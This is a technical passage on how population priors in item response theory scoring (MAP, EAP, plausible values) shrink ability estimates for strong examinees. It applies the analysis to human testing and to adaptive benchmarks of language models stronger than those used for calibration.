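For a strong examinee, the choice between MAP and EAP matters much less than the choice to use a population prior at all. In the earlier 30-item example with b = 2, the MAP estimate for an examinee at θ = 4 was 3.23. EAP gives about 3.27, because items that are too easy give the posterior a longer upper tail, which raises its mean above its peak. With items at b = 4, the lower tail is slightly longer, and EAP gives 3.51 against 3.52 for MAP. The two estimates differ by at most 0.04, while their biases range from 0.48 to 0.77. EAP's better results in the simulations probably come more from its stability over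 the first few items, where Bock and Mislevy also prefer it.

The apparent size of the bias also depends on the measurement scale. *Effects of Scale Transformation and Test-Termination Rule* (2001) compared ML, WLE, EAP and MAP on three scales: θ, the number of correct answers and the score on the ACT, an American college admission test. On a reference test of 30 items, all with a = 1 and b = 0, an estimate of 3.52 for an examinee at θ = 4 would lower the expected score from 29.5 to 29.1, a loss of about a third of one item. In the middle of the scale, the same difference in θ would change the expected score by 3.6 items. Researchers who report bias only in expected correct answers can therefore find almost none at the top of the scale.

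### Starting points and early mistakes

Most of these simulations start every examinee at the middle of the scale. When Wang and Vispoel first sorted examinees into three broad ability groups and started each group at its own level, the bias of the Bayesian methods fell greatly, while the results for ML hardly changed.

A better starting point can spare a strong examinee the uninformative first items. If the prior mean moves with the starting point, the prior also pulls the estimate down less, and this benefit lasts to the end of the test. For example, if the top third of a standard normal population gets a prior centred on its own average, 1.09, with the standard deviation left at 1, the expected bias at θ = 2 under the 0.3 stopping rule falls from −0.18 to −0.08. At θ = 4 it falls from −0.36 to −0.26, a proportionally smaller reduction, because most examinees in the top third are far below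 4.

In *Effects of estimation bias on multiple-category classification*, Yang, Poggio and Glasnapp (2006) found that the starting point also affected classification. They simulated adaptive tests that place examinees in one of several ability categories, using ML, WLE, MAP, EAP and Owen's method. When every examinee started at zero, the Bayesian estimators were more likely to choose a category too close to the middle. With moderately accurate starting values, the Bayesian estimators classified examinees slightly better than ML or WLE, and EAP did best of the three. All five methods needed about the same number of items, 50 or more for most abilities and fewer only below −2 or above 2.

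Classification accuracy can hide bias at the top of the scale because the highest category has no upper limit. If the last boundary is at θ = 2, an examinee at θ = 4 is classified correctly even with an estimate of 3.2. Bias toward the prior mean causes classification errors mainly for examinees just beyond a boundary.

The examinee's own early answers can also cause a bad start. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, studied tests in which the ability estimate drops at first and then keeps rising until the test ends. That pattern suggests that the estimate had not yet climbed to the examinee's true ability. They found that early mistakes by able students can cause considerable underestimation even in a 45-item test. Early lucky guesses by weak students caused much less bias.

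This asymmetry arises because the three-parameter response model has a floor that allows for lucky guesses but no matching allowance for careless mistakes. Two mistakes are therefore much stronger evidence against high ability than two lucky guesses are against low ability. Suppose every item has a = 1 and a guessing floor of 0.2. Missing two items with difficulties 0 and −0.4 is 45 times as likely for an examinee at θ = 2 as for one at θ = 4. Correctly answering two items with difficulties 0 and 0.4 is only 1.75 times as likely for an examinee at θ = −2 as for one at θ = −4, because either could have guessed.

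Rulison and Loken tried to remedy this with a four-parameter response model, which Barton and Lord proposed in 1981. The model puts a ceiling slightly below 100% on the probability of a correct answer, so even an extremely able examinee has some chance of missing an easy item. With a ceiling of 98%, the two mistakes above are about 10 times as likely from the examinee at 2 as from the one at 4, instead of 45 times. Together with a less informative prior, the ceiling reduced bias and root mean squared error for able students who started poorly, because their estimates rose faster afterwards.

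*The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* states that the students in these simulations missed the first two items, and that Liao, Ho, Yen and Cheng obtained similar results in 2012. It also describes a 2007 simulation of non-adaptive tests by Jian, Dai and Peng, in which occasional errors by fairly able examinees on easy items also caused relatively large biases. The four-parameter response model reduced these biases.

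In the following example, the prior lowers the ability estimate more than two early mistakes do. Suppose an examinee at θ = 4 takes the two easy items from the earlier example and then 43 items with b = 4, all with a = 1 and no guessing, and the program scores the answers by MAP with a standard normal prior. If the examinee gets the expected score, the estimate is 3.66. If the examinee misses both easy items and gets the expected score on the rest, the estimate is 3.48. In the MAP equation, each mistake adds nearly 1 to the downward pull on the estimate, and the prior adds about 3.5.

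A real adaptive test would do worse than this, because after two mistakes it would spend many of the remaining 43 items on questions that are too easy. It would probably also begin with highly discriminating items, since these supply the most information. The response model multiplies the effect of each answer by the item's discrimination, so a mistake on an item with a = 2 has twice the effect of a mistake on an item with a = 1. Rulison and Loken therefore compared the four-parameter method with an adaptive test that uses less discriminating items at first, and the four-parameter method did slightly better.

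### Test length and the supply of hard items

Unlike a fixed-length test, a test that stops at a required precision can make up for unsuitable items by including more of them. The table compares the two for an examinee at θ = 4 who gets the expected score on items with a = 1 and no guessing. Scoring again uses MAP with a standard normal prior.

| When the test ends | Bias with items at b = 4 | Bias with items at b = 2 |
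|---|---|---|
| After 30 items | −0.48 | −0.77 |
| After 50 items | −0.30 | −0.54 |
| At a posterior standard deviation of 0.3 | −0.35 (42 items) | −0.41 (72 items) |

With the fixed lengths, the easier items add between a quarter and a third of a unit to the bias. With the variable length, they add only 0.06, but the examinee has to answer 30 more questions. The precision rule therefore limits the bias that a shortage of hard items causes for strong examinees, provided the test can continue long enough.

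In practice, most tests have a maximum length. *Feasibility of applying computerized adaptive testing*, a study of a Korean medical examination, used a limit of 50 items. Students at the lower and upper ends of the ability scale reached it because the bank had too few items of suitable difficulty. More students were at the upper end, so the authors gave priority to writing harder items. For students who reach the limit, a variable-length test effectively has a fixed length. In the table, stopping the easier test at 50 items instead of 72 increases the bias from −0.41 to −0.54.

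Jensema (1977), in *Bayesian tailored testing and the influence of item bank characteristics*, concluded that Bayesian adaptive testing needs an item bank with enough highly discriminating items, a low probability of guessing and difficulties spread evenly over the scale. The even spread is the hard condition to meet for very strong examinees, because developers usually write items for the people they expect to test and so include few at θ = 4.

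ML has this problem too. It has no finite estimate for a perfect score, so the researcher has to impose an upper limit or leave the case out. An examinee at θ = 4 who takes 30 items with b = 2 answers all of them correctly in about 2% of tests. At θ = 6, this happens in 58% of tests, so ML's average bias there depends mostly on the researcher's chosen limit. The low bias that Wang and Vispoel found for ML may not hold for examinees beyond the hardest items in a bank.

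A program can also make better use of the hard items it has. *Bayesian item selection criteria for adaptive testing* (1996) tested several ways of choosing the next question from a set of 300 items. One method uses the whole posterior, and how it would change with each possible answer, instead of the current point estimate. It had excellent mean squared error at the more extreme abilities, and the report recommends it for short adaptive tests. The advantage makes sense because a point estimate is least trustworthy early in an unusual examinee's test, when it may be several units too low. But the method changes only which items the examinee sees, so the final score still shrinks toward the prior mean.

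### Shifted priors and imperfect item parameters

Moving the prior upward is an obvious response to a strong group of examinees. In *Prior Distribution and Entropy in Computer Adaptive Testing Ability Estimation*, Suárez-Cansino, López-Morales and colleagues (2022) proposed building the prior from school records instead of assuming a standard normal distribution. Their method selects the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least, from those that match a given mean, variance and indicators such as the course failure rate. They ran three numerical experiments, with prior means of 1, 1 and 3 and variances of 4, 4 and 1. The third simulated a full adaptive test with a pool of 1,000 items.

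With EAP scoring and the 0.3 stopping rule, a prior with mean 3 should reduce the expected bias for an examinee at θ = 4 from −0.36 to −0.09. The experiments by Suárez-Cansino and colleagues do not test this prediction, because their algorithm uses the prior only while all answers are correct or all are wrong, and then switches to ML. The prior can influence the choice of the first few items but does not directly affect the final estimate. The article also reports example runs rather than the average error over many examinees of known ability.

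In the first two experiments, the probabilities in the fitted priors add up to 1.18 and 1.20 instead of 1, and the priors give failure rates of only 0.47 and 0.34 against a target of 0.6. The wrong total does not affect the ability estimates, because the algorithm rescales the posterior, but it makes the article's comparisons between these priors and normal or uniform distributions hard to interpret. In the third experiment, the total is correct and the resulting prior is almost normal. The article is right to warn more generally that confidence in an inaccurate prior can lengthen a test or severely bias its result.

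Bock and Mislevy simulated fixed abilities and reported the results for each one separately, so a reader can weight those results to estimate the bias for a stronger group within their range, without new runs. For a group with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the linear relation they found implies an average bias of about −0.18 under the 0.3 rule. A simulation that draws examinees from the prior would not show this in its average bias, because errors above and below the mean cancel. A sample of 1,000 examinees drawn from the prior would also contain only one or two above θ = 3. For a group centred at 3.5, Bock and Mislevy's grid is too short, so the expected bias can be calculated only from the formula.

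Simulated answers also fit the scoring model better than real ones do. In the basic design, the program generates answers from the same item parameters it later uses for scoring, as if calibration had been perfect. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* points out that operational adaptive tests likewise treat estimated parameters as known, which makes the reported standard errors too small. If the calibration error is large, the ability estimates also become less accurate, especially at the extremes.

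Estimates are worst at the extremes partly because calibration data are scarce there. If 1,000 examinees from a standard normal population try an item with a = 1 and b = 4, about 28 will answer it correctly. Even if the calibrators knew every examinee's ability and the item's discrimination exactly, the standard error of the estimated difficulty would be about 0.2, compared with 0.07 for an item at b = 0. With 100 examinees, about three would answer correctly, and the standard error would be about 0.6.

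Random errors of this kind partly cancel over a long test, but an adaptive program selects the items that appear most informative, and some appear so only because of chance errors in calibration. This problem, known as capitalisation on chance, can raise a strong examinee's score. Very hard items are rare in most banks, so many of those that seem hardest are somewhat easier than their estimated difficulty. Correct answers to such items bias the ability estimate upward, which offsets some of the downward pull from the prior.

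## Group differences and growth in human testing

The simulations so far follow one examinee at a time, but measuring progress means comparing examinees. If the scorer uses the same prior for an older group and a stronger, newer one, the estimated gap between them may be too small. Researchers in health and education have studied whether this happens, using samples large enough to distinguish bias from chance.

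### Two groups scored with one prior

In *Biases and Power for Groups Comparison on Subjective Health Measurements*, Hamel, Hardouin and colleagues (2012) simulated two groups of patients answering 5 or 10 yes/no items, as short as many real health scales. Here θ represents something like quality of life instead of ability, but the formulas are the same. The answers followed the Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination. Each group had 50 to 400 members and a standard deviation of 1, and the group means differed by 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. They simulated each combination 1,000 times.

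One method scored all patients by EAP with a single normal prior fitted to both groups together. Whenever the groups really differed, it underestimated the difference by more than 30%, as the shrinkage factor from the normal approximation predicts. Five such items supply about one unit of information for a typical patient, so the estimated gap should be about half the true gap. Ten items supply about two units, so it should be two thirds. The table gives results for a true gap of 0.5 and 200 patients per group. The last two columns instead show how often a test at the 5% level found a difference between groups that had none.

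| Method | Estimated gap, 5 items | Estimated gap, 10 items | False alarms, 5 items | False alarms, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, one prior for everyone | 0.25 | 0.34 | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| WLE | 0.46 | 0.49 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| EAP, separate prior mean for each group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33.8% | 20.3% |
| Group difference as a parameter of the response model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Larger groups made the estimate of the gap more precise but did not reduce its bias. The result was also the same whether the scorer knew the item difficulties or had to estimate them. Of the factors Hamel and colleagues varied, only the number of items made much difference. Going from 5 to 10 items recovered, on average, another 15% of the true gap.

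Giving each group its own prior mean removed the bias but produced many false alarms. With five items, the prior roughly halves the standard deviation of the estimates within each group, while the gap between the groups, including any gap due to chance, stays at full size. A standard significance test therefore uses a standard error about half as large as it should be. In the normal approximation, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 33%, almost exactly what the simulation found. The last method in the table avoids the problem by estimating the difference directly from the answers, without scoring individual patients. Of the methods based on a response model, it was the only one that Hamel and colleagues called unbiased.

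The biased method detected real differences as often as the best unbiased one. With 200 patients per group, five items and a gap of 0.5, both detected the gap 93.5% of the time. The single prior shrinks the spread of the patients along with the gap, so the ratio of gap to spread hardly changes. The estimated gap divided by the standard deviation of the estimates is 0.35 for both EAP and WLE. A researcher who only tests whether the groups differ will therefore not notice the shrinkage.

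Hamel and colleagues also compared 591 French blue-collar workers with 828 other workers on a four-item scale of how far health limits daily activities. The estimated gap was 0.18 using EAP with one prior, 0.29 using WLE and 0.32 using direct estimation. The true gap is unknown, but the estimates fall in the same order as in the simulation.

### Plausible values and conditioned priors

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, and the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares countries, are large surveys designed to measure groups accurately while keeping each pupil's test short. Individual estimates are therefore imprecise, and a single prior would considerably shrink the differences between groups in every report.

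Survey organisations use a method from the psychometrician Robert Mislevy, whose *Randomization-Based Inferences About Latent Variables From Complex Samples* (1988) applied multiple imputation to abilities, which nobody can observe directly. The statistician Donald Rubin had developed multiple imputation for missing survey answers. The organisation first predicts each pupil's ability from background variables such as sex, family income and parental education, and uses the prediction as the mean of that pupil's prior. This step is called conditioning. The pupil's test answers turn the prior into a posterior, and the organisation draws several random values from it, typically 5 or 10, called plausible values. An analyst repeats the analysis with each set of draws and averages the results. The variation between the sets shows how uncertain the abilities are.

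Plausible values are useful because these random draws have the right spread. Bhaktha and Lechner (2021), in *To Score or Not to Score?*, note that EAP estimates vary too little across people and WLE estimates too much. Jacob and Rothstein (2016), in *The Measurement of Student Ability in Modern Assessment Systems*, explain that in a large sample the variance of plausible values equals the variance of ability. But plausible values cannot restore a group difference that the prior leaves out. In the simulation by Hamel and colleagues, plausible values from a single prior estimated a true gap of 0.5 as 0.25, as EAP did. When the prior included group membership, the estimate was 0.49.

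A survey can report accurate gaps between the groups in its prior but understate gaps between groups that the prior leaves out. Jacob and Rothstein point out that NAEP conditions on hundreds of pupil and school characteristics, but not on whether a school offers performance pay or how a state finances its schools. A study of such a policy that uses NAEP scores may therefore underestimate its effect.

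Shrinkage understates a policy's effect more when the prior uses background variables that predict ability well. Suppose the answers supply 4 units of information, ability has a variance of 1, and a policy unrelated to pupils' backgrounds raises ability by 0.30. With one prior for all pupils, the measured effect is 0.24. If background variables explain half of the variance in ability, the variance of each pupil's prior falls to 0.5, and the measured effect falls to 0.20. The narrower prior predicts individual pupils' ability better, but it reduces the weight on the answers, which are the only evidence of the policy's effect.

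As in the earlier example of girls and boys, conditioning gives pupils with identical answers different scores if their backgrounds differ. This does not distort the average gap between the groups, because within each group the prior raises low scores and lowers high ones. But such scores would be hard to defend on a report card. According to Jacob and Rothstein, most state accountability tests use ML or a variant of it instead.

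The best score also depends on the analysis. When Bhaktha and Lechner simulated studies that used a skill to predict another outcome, WLE scores from short, unreliable scales could bias the skill's coefficient by up to 55%, while EAP scores led to only small biases. Plausible values performed well throughout, but Schofield, Junker and colleagues (2014) show that standard plausible values can also mislead when the skill is a predictor, because the survey's conditioning restricts the form of the relationship that an analyst can study. *Plausible Values and Multilevel Models in Large Scale Assessments* (2025) reports that when the prior ignores the grouping of pupils in schools, estimates of regression effects still approach the right values in large samples, but standard errors and confidence intervals are invalid.

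### The share of pupils above a cut score

Many education systems report the percentage of pupils who reach a given level, and shrinkage can change that percentage. Jacob (2016), in *Student test scores*, reproduces a comparison from Kolen and Tong (2010). On a 41-item test, 10.8% of pupils reached the top level with unshrunken scores and 8.2% with shrunken scores. On a 20-item test, the unshrunken figure rose to 13.1%, because luck affects scores more on a shorter test.

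Neither figure for the long test is likely to be the true share. Unshrunken scores spread pupils out too much and shrunken scores too little, so removing the prior replaces an undercount of exceptional pupils with an overcount. If abilities and errors are both normal, the two figures imply a reliability of about 0.89 and a true share of about 9.5%. The errors grow in relative terms as the cut rises. At three standard deviations above the mean, with the same reliability, a true share of 0.13% would appear as 0.07% with shrunken scores and 0.23% with unshrunken ones.

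Shrinkage has the opposite effect when the cut score is low. In a simulation with a pass mark below the average, Jacob found that shrunken scores produced fewer schools with very low pass rates and more with very high ones. The prior raised some weak pupils' scores above the mark but could not lower a strong pupil's score below it.

### Growth between grades and between occasions

To follow pupils across grades, test makers build a vertical scale, which puts tests of increasing difficulty on a common scale. Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, treat vertical scaling as a special type of scaling with its own designs and methods. The choice of estimator affects how much growth the scale shows, though not always in the expected direction. Kim (2007), in *A comparison of calibration methods and proficiency estimators*, measured the distance between grades in within-grade standard deviations and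 found larger distances with EAP than with ML.

This is consistent with the shrinkage formula, because the standard deviation used as the unit shrinks too. If one prior covers all grades and the approximation holds, EAP and ML give the same standardised distance, as EAP and WLE did for the patients. ML's occasional extreme estimates can then make its standardised distance smaller by inflating the spread within grades. Another possible cause is a separate prior mean for each grade, which preserves the distance between grades while the spread within each narrows. With a reliability of 0.8, a true distance of 0.50 standard deviations would then appear as 0.56 with EAP and 0.45 with ML.

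Measured growth also depends on the scale. Jacob and Rothstein cite a 2013 study by Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang of the test-score gap between Black and white American children. Between kindergarten and third grade, the change in the gap ranged from zero to 0.6 standard deviations, depending on how they rescaled the scores. Such rescaling stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others but keeps pupils in the same order. Even after removing the effect of the prior, an analyst may still have no reason to treat a one-unit gain at the top of the scale as equal to a one-unit gain in the middle.

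Clinicians face the same problem with single patients. They often use the reliable change index, which divides the difference between a patient's scores before and after treatment by the standard error of that difference. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, simulated tests of 5, 10 and 20 items on which lower scores mean milder symptoms. True improvements were 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 units. They compared WLE with several versions of EAP that all used a standard normal prior before treatment. For scores after treatment, they either kept the prior mean at 0 or lowered it by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

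When patients had really improved, EAP with an unmoved prior was generally more biased than WLE. The bias was smallest when the prior had moved by about as much as the patient. The weighted-average formula shows why. If both tests are equally informative and the answers have weight w,

estimated change = w × true change + (1 − w) × shift of the prior mean

With w = 0.8, an improvement of 0.5 appears as 0.40 if the prior stays fixed and as 0.50 if the prior also moves by 0.5. But moving the prior also makes a patient who hasn't changed appear to improve by 0.10. Chalmers and Campbell found this small bias as well, but it did not raise the false alarm rate above the intended level. They also warn about patients who get worse while the group improves. If the prior has moved 0.8 toward health, a patient who worsens by 0.5 appears to have worsened by only 0.24.

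In every condition, EAP had a smaller root mean squared error than WLE, even though the simulated patients ranged from −2.5 to 3.5. Shrinkage makes a single score less accurate beyond about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, but when both tests use the same prior, most of the bias cancels in the subtraction. The remaining bias depends on the size of the change, not on the patient's distance from the mean. In the normal approximation with a standard normal prior, EAP measures a change more accurately than ML when the true change is below √(4 + 2/I). With 7.5 units of information, that limit is 2.07, which is above the largest simulated change of 1.5.

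In *Effectiveness of Item Response Theory (IRT) Proficiency Estimation Methods*, Kim, Moses and Yoo (2015) found a similar trade-off for single scores on tests that adapt in blocks of items. At extreme proficiency levels, Bayesian estimates had more bias but less total error than estimates made without a prior. This is compatible with the earlier break-even calculation if ML is less precise at the extremes than the approximation assumes, as it was in Wang and Vispoel's study.

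### How far the comparison with AI models holds

A prior fitted on older AI models leaves out whatever sets a new model apart from them, just as NAEP left out a policy that some pupils were under, so the new model's measured advantage should be too small. The size of the loss in the health simulation doesn't apply here, however. A five-item questionnaire supplies about one unit of information, while 30 well-matched items supply 7.5, which reduces the loss from a half to 12%. But the patient groups were at most 0.8 apart, and the items suited both. An AI model far above its predecessors may face mostly easy items, which is why a true gain of 1.00 appeared as 0.63 in the earlier 30-item example.

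Refitting the prior with new AI models in the sample helps only if there are enough of them. Hamel and colleagues fitted their prior to equal numbers from both groups, and it still removed a third to a half of the gap in most conditions. A larger gap would widen such a prior, which would then shrink estimates less. For two equally large groups 3 units apart, with test information of 7.5, a prior fitted to both reduces the gap by only 4%. With one new model among 100 examinees, the prior hardly widens and still reduces the gap by 11%.

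The more important difference is that a new AI model is a single examinee. Its expected bias is the same as that of a group at the same ability, but the methods that corrected this bias in human testing all estimate the new group's mean from its members. With only one member, the best estimate of that mean is the examinee's own ML estimate, so shrinking toward it changes nothing and the group correction amounts to leaving out the prior. Chalmers and Campbell reach a similar conclusion for patients and recommend WLE until enough post-treatment data are available.

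A tester could instead raise the prior mean on other grounds, such as facts about how developers built the AI model. Under the formula for change, if the answers have a weight of 0.88, raising the mean by 1 unit adds 0.12 units to the reported gain, whatever the AI model answers. That may be acceptable for predicting ability, but it is circular for measuring progress, because the tester has assumed part of the gain.

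Shrinkage can also make a long-run trend less accurate even when it improves each comparison between successive generations, because the bias adds up. Suppose each new AI model is 0.8 units stronger than the last, and every model takes an equally informative test (I = 7.5) under the same standard normal prior. Over one generation, EAP understates the gain by 0.09 on average, but its typical error is 0.47, compared with 0.52 for ML. Over five generations, the true gain is 4 units and EAP understates it by 0.47 on average. Its typical error rises to 0.65, while ML's stays at 0.52.

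Shrinkage is easier to justify when someone picks an AI model for its score, because the top model among hundreds on a leaderboard probably had some luck. Luck is a weaker reason for lowering the estimate for a new model that a tester chose before seeing any of its answers.

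## Tests of language models stronger than those used for calibration

Adaptive tests of language models score each new model with item parameters fitted to older models. Applying the bias formula to a stronger model requires knowing each test's prior and how much information its items supply.

### Estimators and priors in current tests

The table below includes two tests described earlier, Fluid Benchmarking (Hofmann and colleagues) and ATLAS (Li and colleagues). A third test comes from *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026), which extends adaptive testing to tasks such as translation and summarisation, where each answer earns a score between 0 and 1. Its program, the adaptive ranker, ranks several language models with as few items as possible.

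| | Fluid Benchmarking | ATLAS | Adaptive ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response model | Two-parameter | Three-parameter | A difficulty for each item, one noise level for all |
| Ability estimate | MAP | EAP, starting from θ = 0 | Normal posterior, updated after each item |
| Prior variance | Not given in the main text | Not given | 25 |
| Calibration population | 102 language models | 3,467 to 4,680, depending on the benchmark | 17, each at four randomness settings |
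| Items per examinee | A fixed number, from 10 to 500 | 30 to 500, until the standard error is small enough | At least 10, until the order is clear |

Balkır and colleagues describe the usual prior as normal, with mean 0 and a variance that the tester chooses. Their own program instead centres the prior on the median item difficulty and gives it a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5). A prior this wide has almost no effect on the score. Suppose an examinee is four units above the prior mean and answers ten well-matched items with a = 1. Under the weighted-average formula, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 pulls the estimate 1.14 units toward its mean, while one with a standard deviation of 5 pulls it only 0.06 units.

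The width of the prior matters especially here because this program stops testing a model as soon as its place in the ranking is clear. A model far ahead of the rest may therefore finish after very few items, and a narrow prior would lower its score more than any other model's.

The calculations below for Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS assume a standard normal prior, a common default. A wider prior would reduce every calculated pull. With well-matched items of a = 1, the pull in Fluid Benchmarking would be 29% of the distance from the prior mean after 10 items and 0.8% after 500. The real figures are probably smaller, because the program tends to select items with high discrimination. Any upper limit on θ would also cap the EAP estimates in ATLAS, but Li and colleagues do not give one.

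### Checks that shrinkage would pass

Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on six language models, each at 61 to 94 points during training. Early in training, a model answers almost at random, so many of these examinees are far below the calibration population rather than above it.

Their measures of quality are also insensitive to shrinkage. One compares a model's predicted rank on a benchmark with its rank on a related benchmark. Another correlates the order of the training checkpoints with the order of their scores. Neither changes if shrinkage keeps the scores in the same order. A third measure, for noise, divides the sum of the absolute changes in score between successive checkpoints by the total change from first to last. If a prior shrinks every change by 12%, the numerator and denominator both fall by 12%, and the ratio stays the same.

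Balkır and colleagues also judge their program by its rankings. They randomly divided 21 language models into training and test sets, with four test models at a time, and compared the program's ranking with the ranking from the full dataset. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.75 with 2% of the full evaluation budget, 0.13 higher than with random sampling. This supports using the program to choose between models, but it provides no evidence about the distances between them. The test models were chosen at random, so they were no stronger on average than the others.

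### Items that no calibration model solved

Hofmann and colleagues discuss a new model that is better than every calibration model. The test quickly moves to the hardest items, including those that no calibration model answered correctly. Calibration gives this last group effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot distinguish between them. They note that ability estimates can still exceed those of the calibration models, but recommend updating the item parameters regularly.

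An item that every calibration model fails could have any of a wide range of difficulties. Suppose the abilities of 102 models are drawn from a standard normal distribution and every item has discrimination a = 1. There is then a 66% chance that all 102 fail an item with difficulty b = 6, and a 94% chance for an item with b = 8. Hofmann and colleagues place priors on the item parameters during calibration, and for these items the priors largely determine the fitted difficulty.

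If the fitted difficulty is too low, the ability estimate will be too low as well, and removing the prior on ability would not correct it.

Wrong answer keys add to the problem. In MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in a random set of 100, but only 0.01 in a set of 100 chosen by Fluid Benchmarking. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the method rarely selects them. This protection may fail for a model stronger than the calibration population. The calibration models are especially likely to all be marked wrong on a mislabelled question, and its fitted discrimination then also depends mostly on a prior.

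In ATLAS, Li and colleagues discard items on which the answers hardly vary, including any that none of the more than 3,000 models solved. They also require a correlation of at least 0.1 between success on an item and total score, which can remove good items that are extremely difficult. If three models out of 3,000 solve an item, and their total scores are on average three standard deviations above the rest, the correlation is only 0.095. The filters make calibration more stable, but they remove items that could separate a much stronger model from the best models used for calibration.

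In the adaptive ranker, the limit comes from a rescaling step. Balkır and colleagues calculate an item's difficulty from its average score among the calibration models. Because these averages often fall in a narrow range, the researchers first stretch them to fill the interval from just above 0 to just below 1. The difficulty of the hardest item then depends on the end point they chose, however hard that item really is. The wide prior on ability does not affect this step.

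### ATLAS on later models

Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on newer models using ARC, a benchmark of science questions. They calibrated the items on 2,998 language models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 released later, leaving out 844 with no known release date. They separately calibrated on 3,296 models and held out all 321 members of the Mixtral family, which has a different architecture. The table gives the mean absolute difference between each model's adaptive score and its score from the whole item bank.

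| Standard error at which the test stops | Average items (random split) | Random split | Mixtral family held out | Later models held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 0.2 | 35 | 0.120 | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.162 |

The error was 31% to 50% larger for later models than for a random selection of models. It hardly changed for the Mixtral family, so an unfamiliar architecture alone did not make the ability estimates worse. Li and colleagues conclude that the calibration transfers reasonably well to newer models.

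These figures are absolute errors, so they count overestimates and underestimates alike. Li and colleagues report no signed errors for the strongest models and don't show that the later models were stronger on average. The average understatement cannot be larger than the average absolute error, so for the 322 later models as a group it is at most 0.13 to 0.16, depending on the stopping threshold. This is small, since Li and colleagues put the abilities of language models between about −3 and 3, but the understatement could be larger for the few strongest models.

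The pattern across the thresholds is evidence against the prior as the main cause. If the later models have the same roughly normal random errors as the others, plus a common downward bias, the bias needed to produce the observed increases is nearly constant, at about 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 for the three thresholds.

A prior would produce a different pattern. When the standard error reaches 0.1, the answers supply 100 units of information, so a standard normal prior moves the estimate only 1% of the way toward the prior mean. At a standard error of 0.2, it moves the estimate nearly 4% of the way. For a model at θ = 2, the expected shift is 0.02 at the first threshold and 0.08 at the second. For the prior to cause a bias of 0.11 at the first threshold, the average later model would have to be 11 standard deviations above the mean, far outside the range that Li and colleagues describe.

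This argument assumes that the tests of later models reached their target precision. A very strong model's test may run out of suitable questions and stop at the 500-item limit with much less information, which would give the prior more influence. Li and colleagues give average test lengths only for the random split, where 89 items were enough for the strictest threshold.

The additional error may come from changes in which items are difficult for language models. For example, if developers began to train on similar science questions, some items would become easier while others stayed hard. A short test would then agree less well with the full bank, with errors in both directions. This would affect all three thresholds, as the results show.

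The choice of reference also complicates the comparison, because the adaptive score is an EAP estimate while the whole-bank score is a WLE, which uses no population prior. Li and colleagues repeated the random-split comparison with EAP for both scores. On ARC, the errors changed little, from 0.084, 0.120 and 0.117 to 0.089, 0.116 and 0.126. On HellaSwag, the error at the strictest threshold fell from 0.157 to 0.087.

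Shrinkage is unlikely to explain the change in error on HellaSwag. That bank has 5,600 items, and about 41 well-chosen ones are enough to reach a standard error of 0.1. With the whole bank, a standard normal prior should move a typical score by less than 1% of its distance from the mean. But the whole-bank EAP and WLE scores must differ by at least 0.07 on average to change the error this much. Some other difference between the estimators, perhaps in the limits each sets on θ, more likely explains it. Attributing every gap between EAP and WLE scores to the prior could overstate the prior's effect.

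The comparison also cannot detect errors that the two scores share. Both scores use the same item bank and item parameters estimated from the older models. If calibration has made the hardest items look too easy, both scores will be too low, and the difference between them may be small.

### Predicting the accuracy of stronger models

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) deliberately tested models stronger than those used for calibration. They compared 11 ways of estimating a language model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from at most 50 of its questions, using 19 benchmarks with results for between 83 and 448 models each. Most of the methods learn from the full results of source models and apply what they learn to target models.

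In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose the source models at random, so the targets were similar to them. In the second, the sources were the weakest half of the models and the targets were the strongest 30%. If accuracy reflects a single, normally distributed ability, the average target in the second experiment was about 3.2 of the sources' standard deviations above the sources' mean. The researchers repeated both experiments 100 times, then again with 100 and 200 questions.

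The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. P-IRT uses a response model to estimate the new model's ability from the sampled questions and predict its success on all the others. It then combines these predictions with the observed results on the sampled questions. GP-IRT averages the P-IRT estimate with a weighted score on the sampled questions.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Similar targets, 200 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
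|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Sample average corrected by regression | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Learning from past models clearly helped when the target models were similar to them, but for stronger targets it usually gave a worse estimate than averaging scores on 50 random questions. The six methods not in the table had errors of 5.6 to 16.6 points for stronger targets.

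P-IRT is the closest of these methods to an adaptive test score, and it did far better than ridge regression. Its error for stronger models rose to 5.1 points, only slightly higher than a random sample's. Zhang and colleagues report absolute errors, so the direction of the error is again unknown. They also do not say whether P-IRT's ability estimate uses a prior.

A standard normal prior could produce an error of about this size. For an examinee at θ = 3.2 on a benchmark where every question has a = 1 and b = 2, true accuracy is 77%. If the examinee gets the expected score on 50 questions, the MAP estimate is 2.90, which implies an accuracy of 71%. The shortfall of 5.8 points is slightly more than P-IRT's average error.

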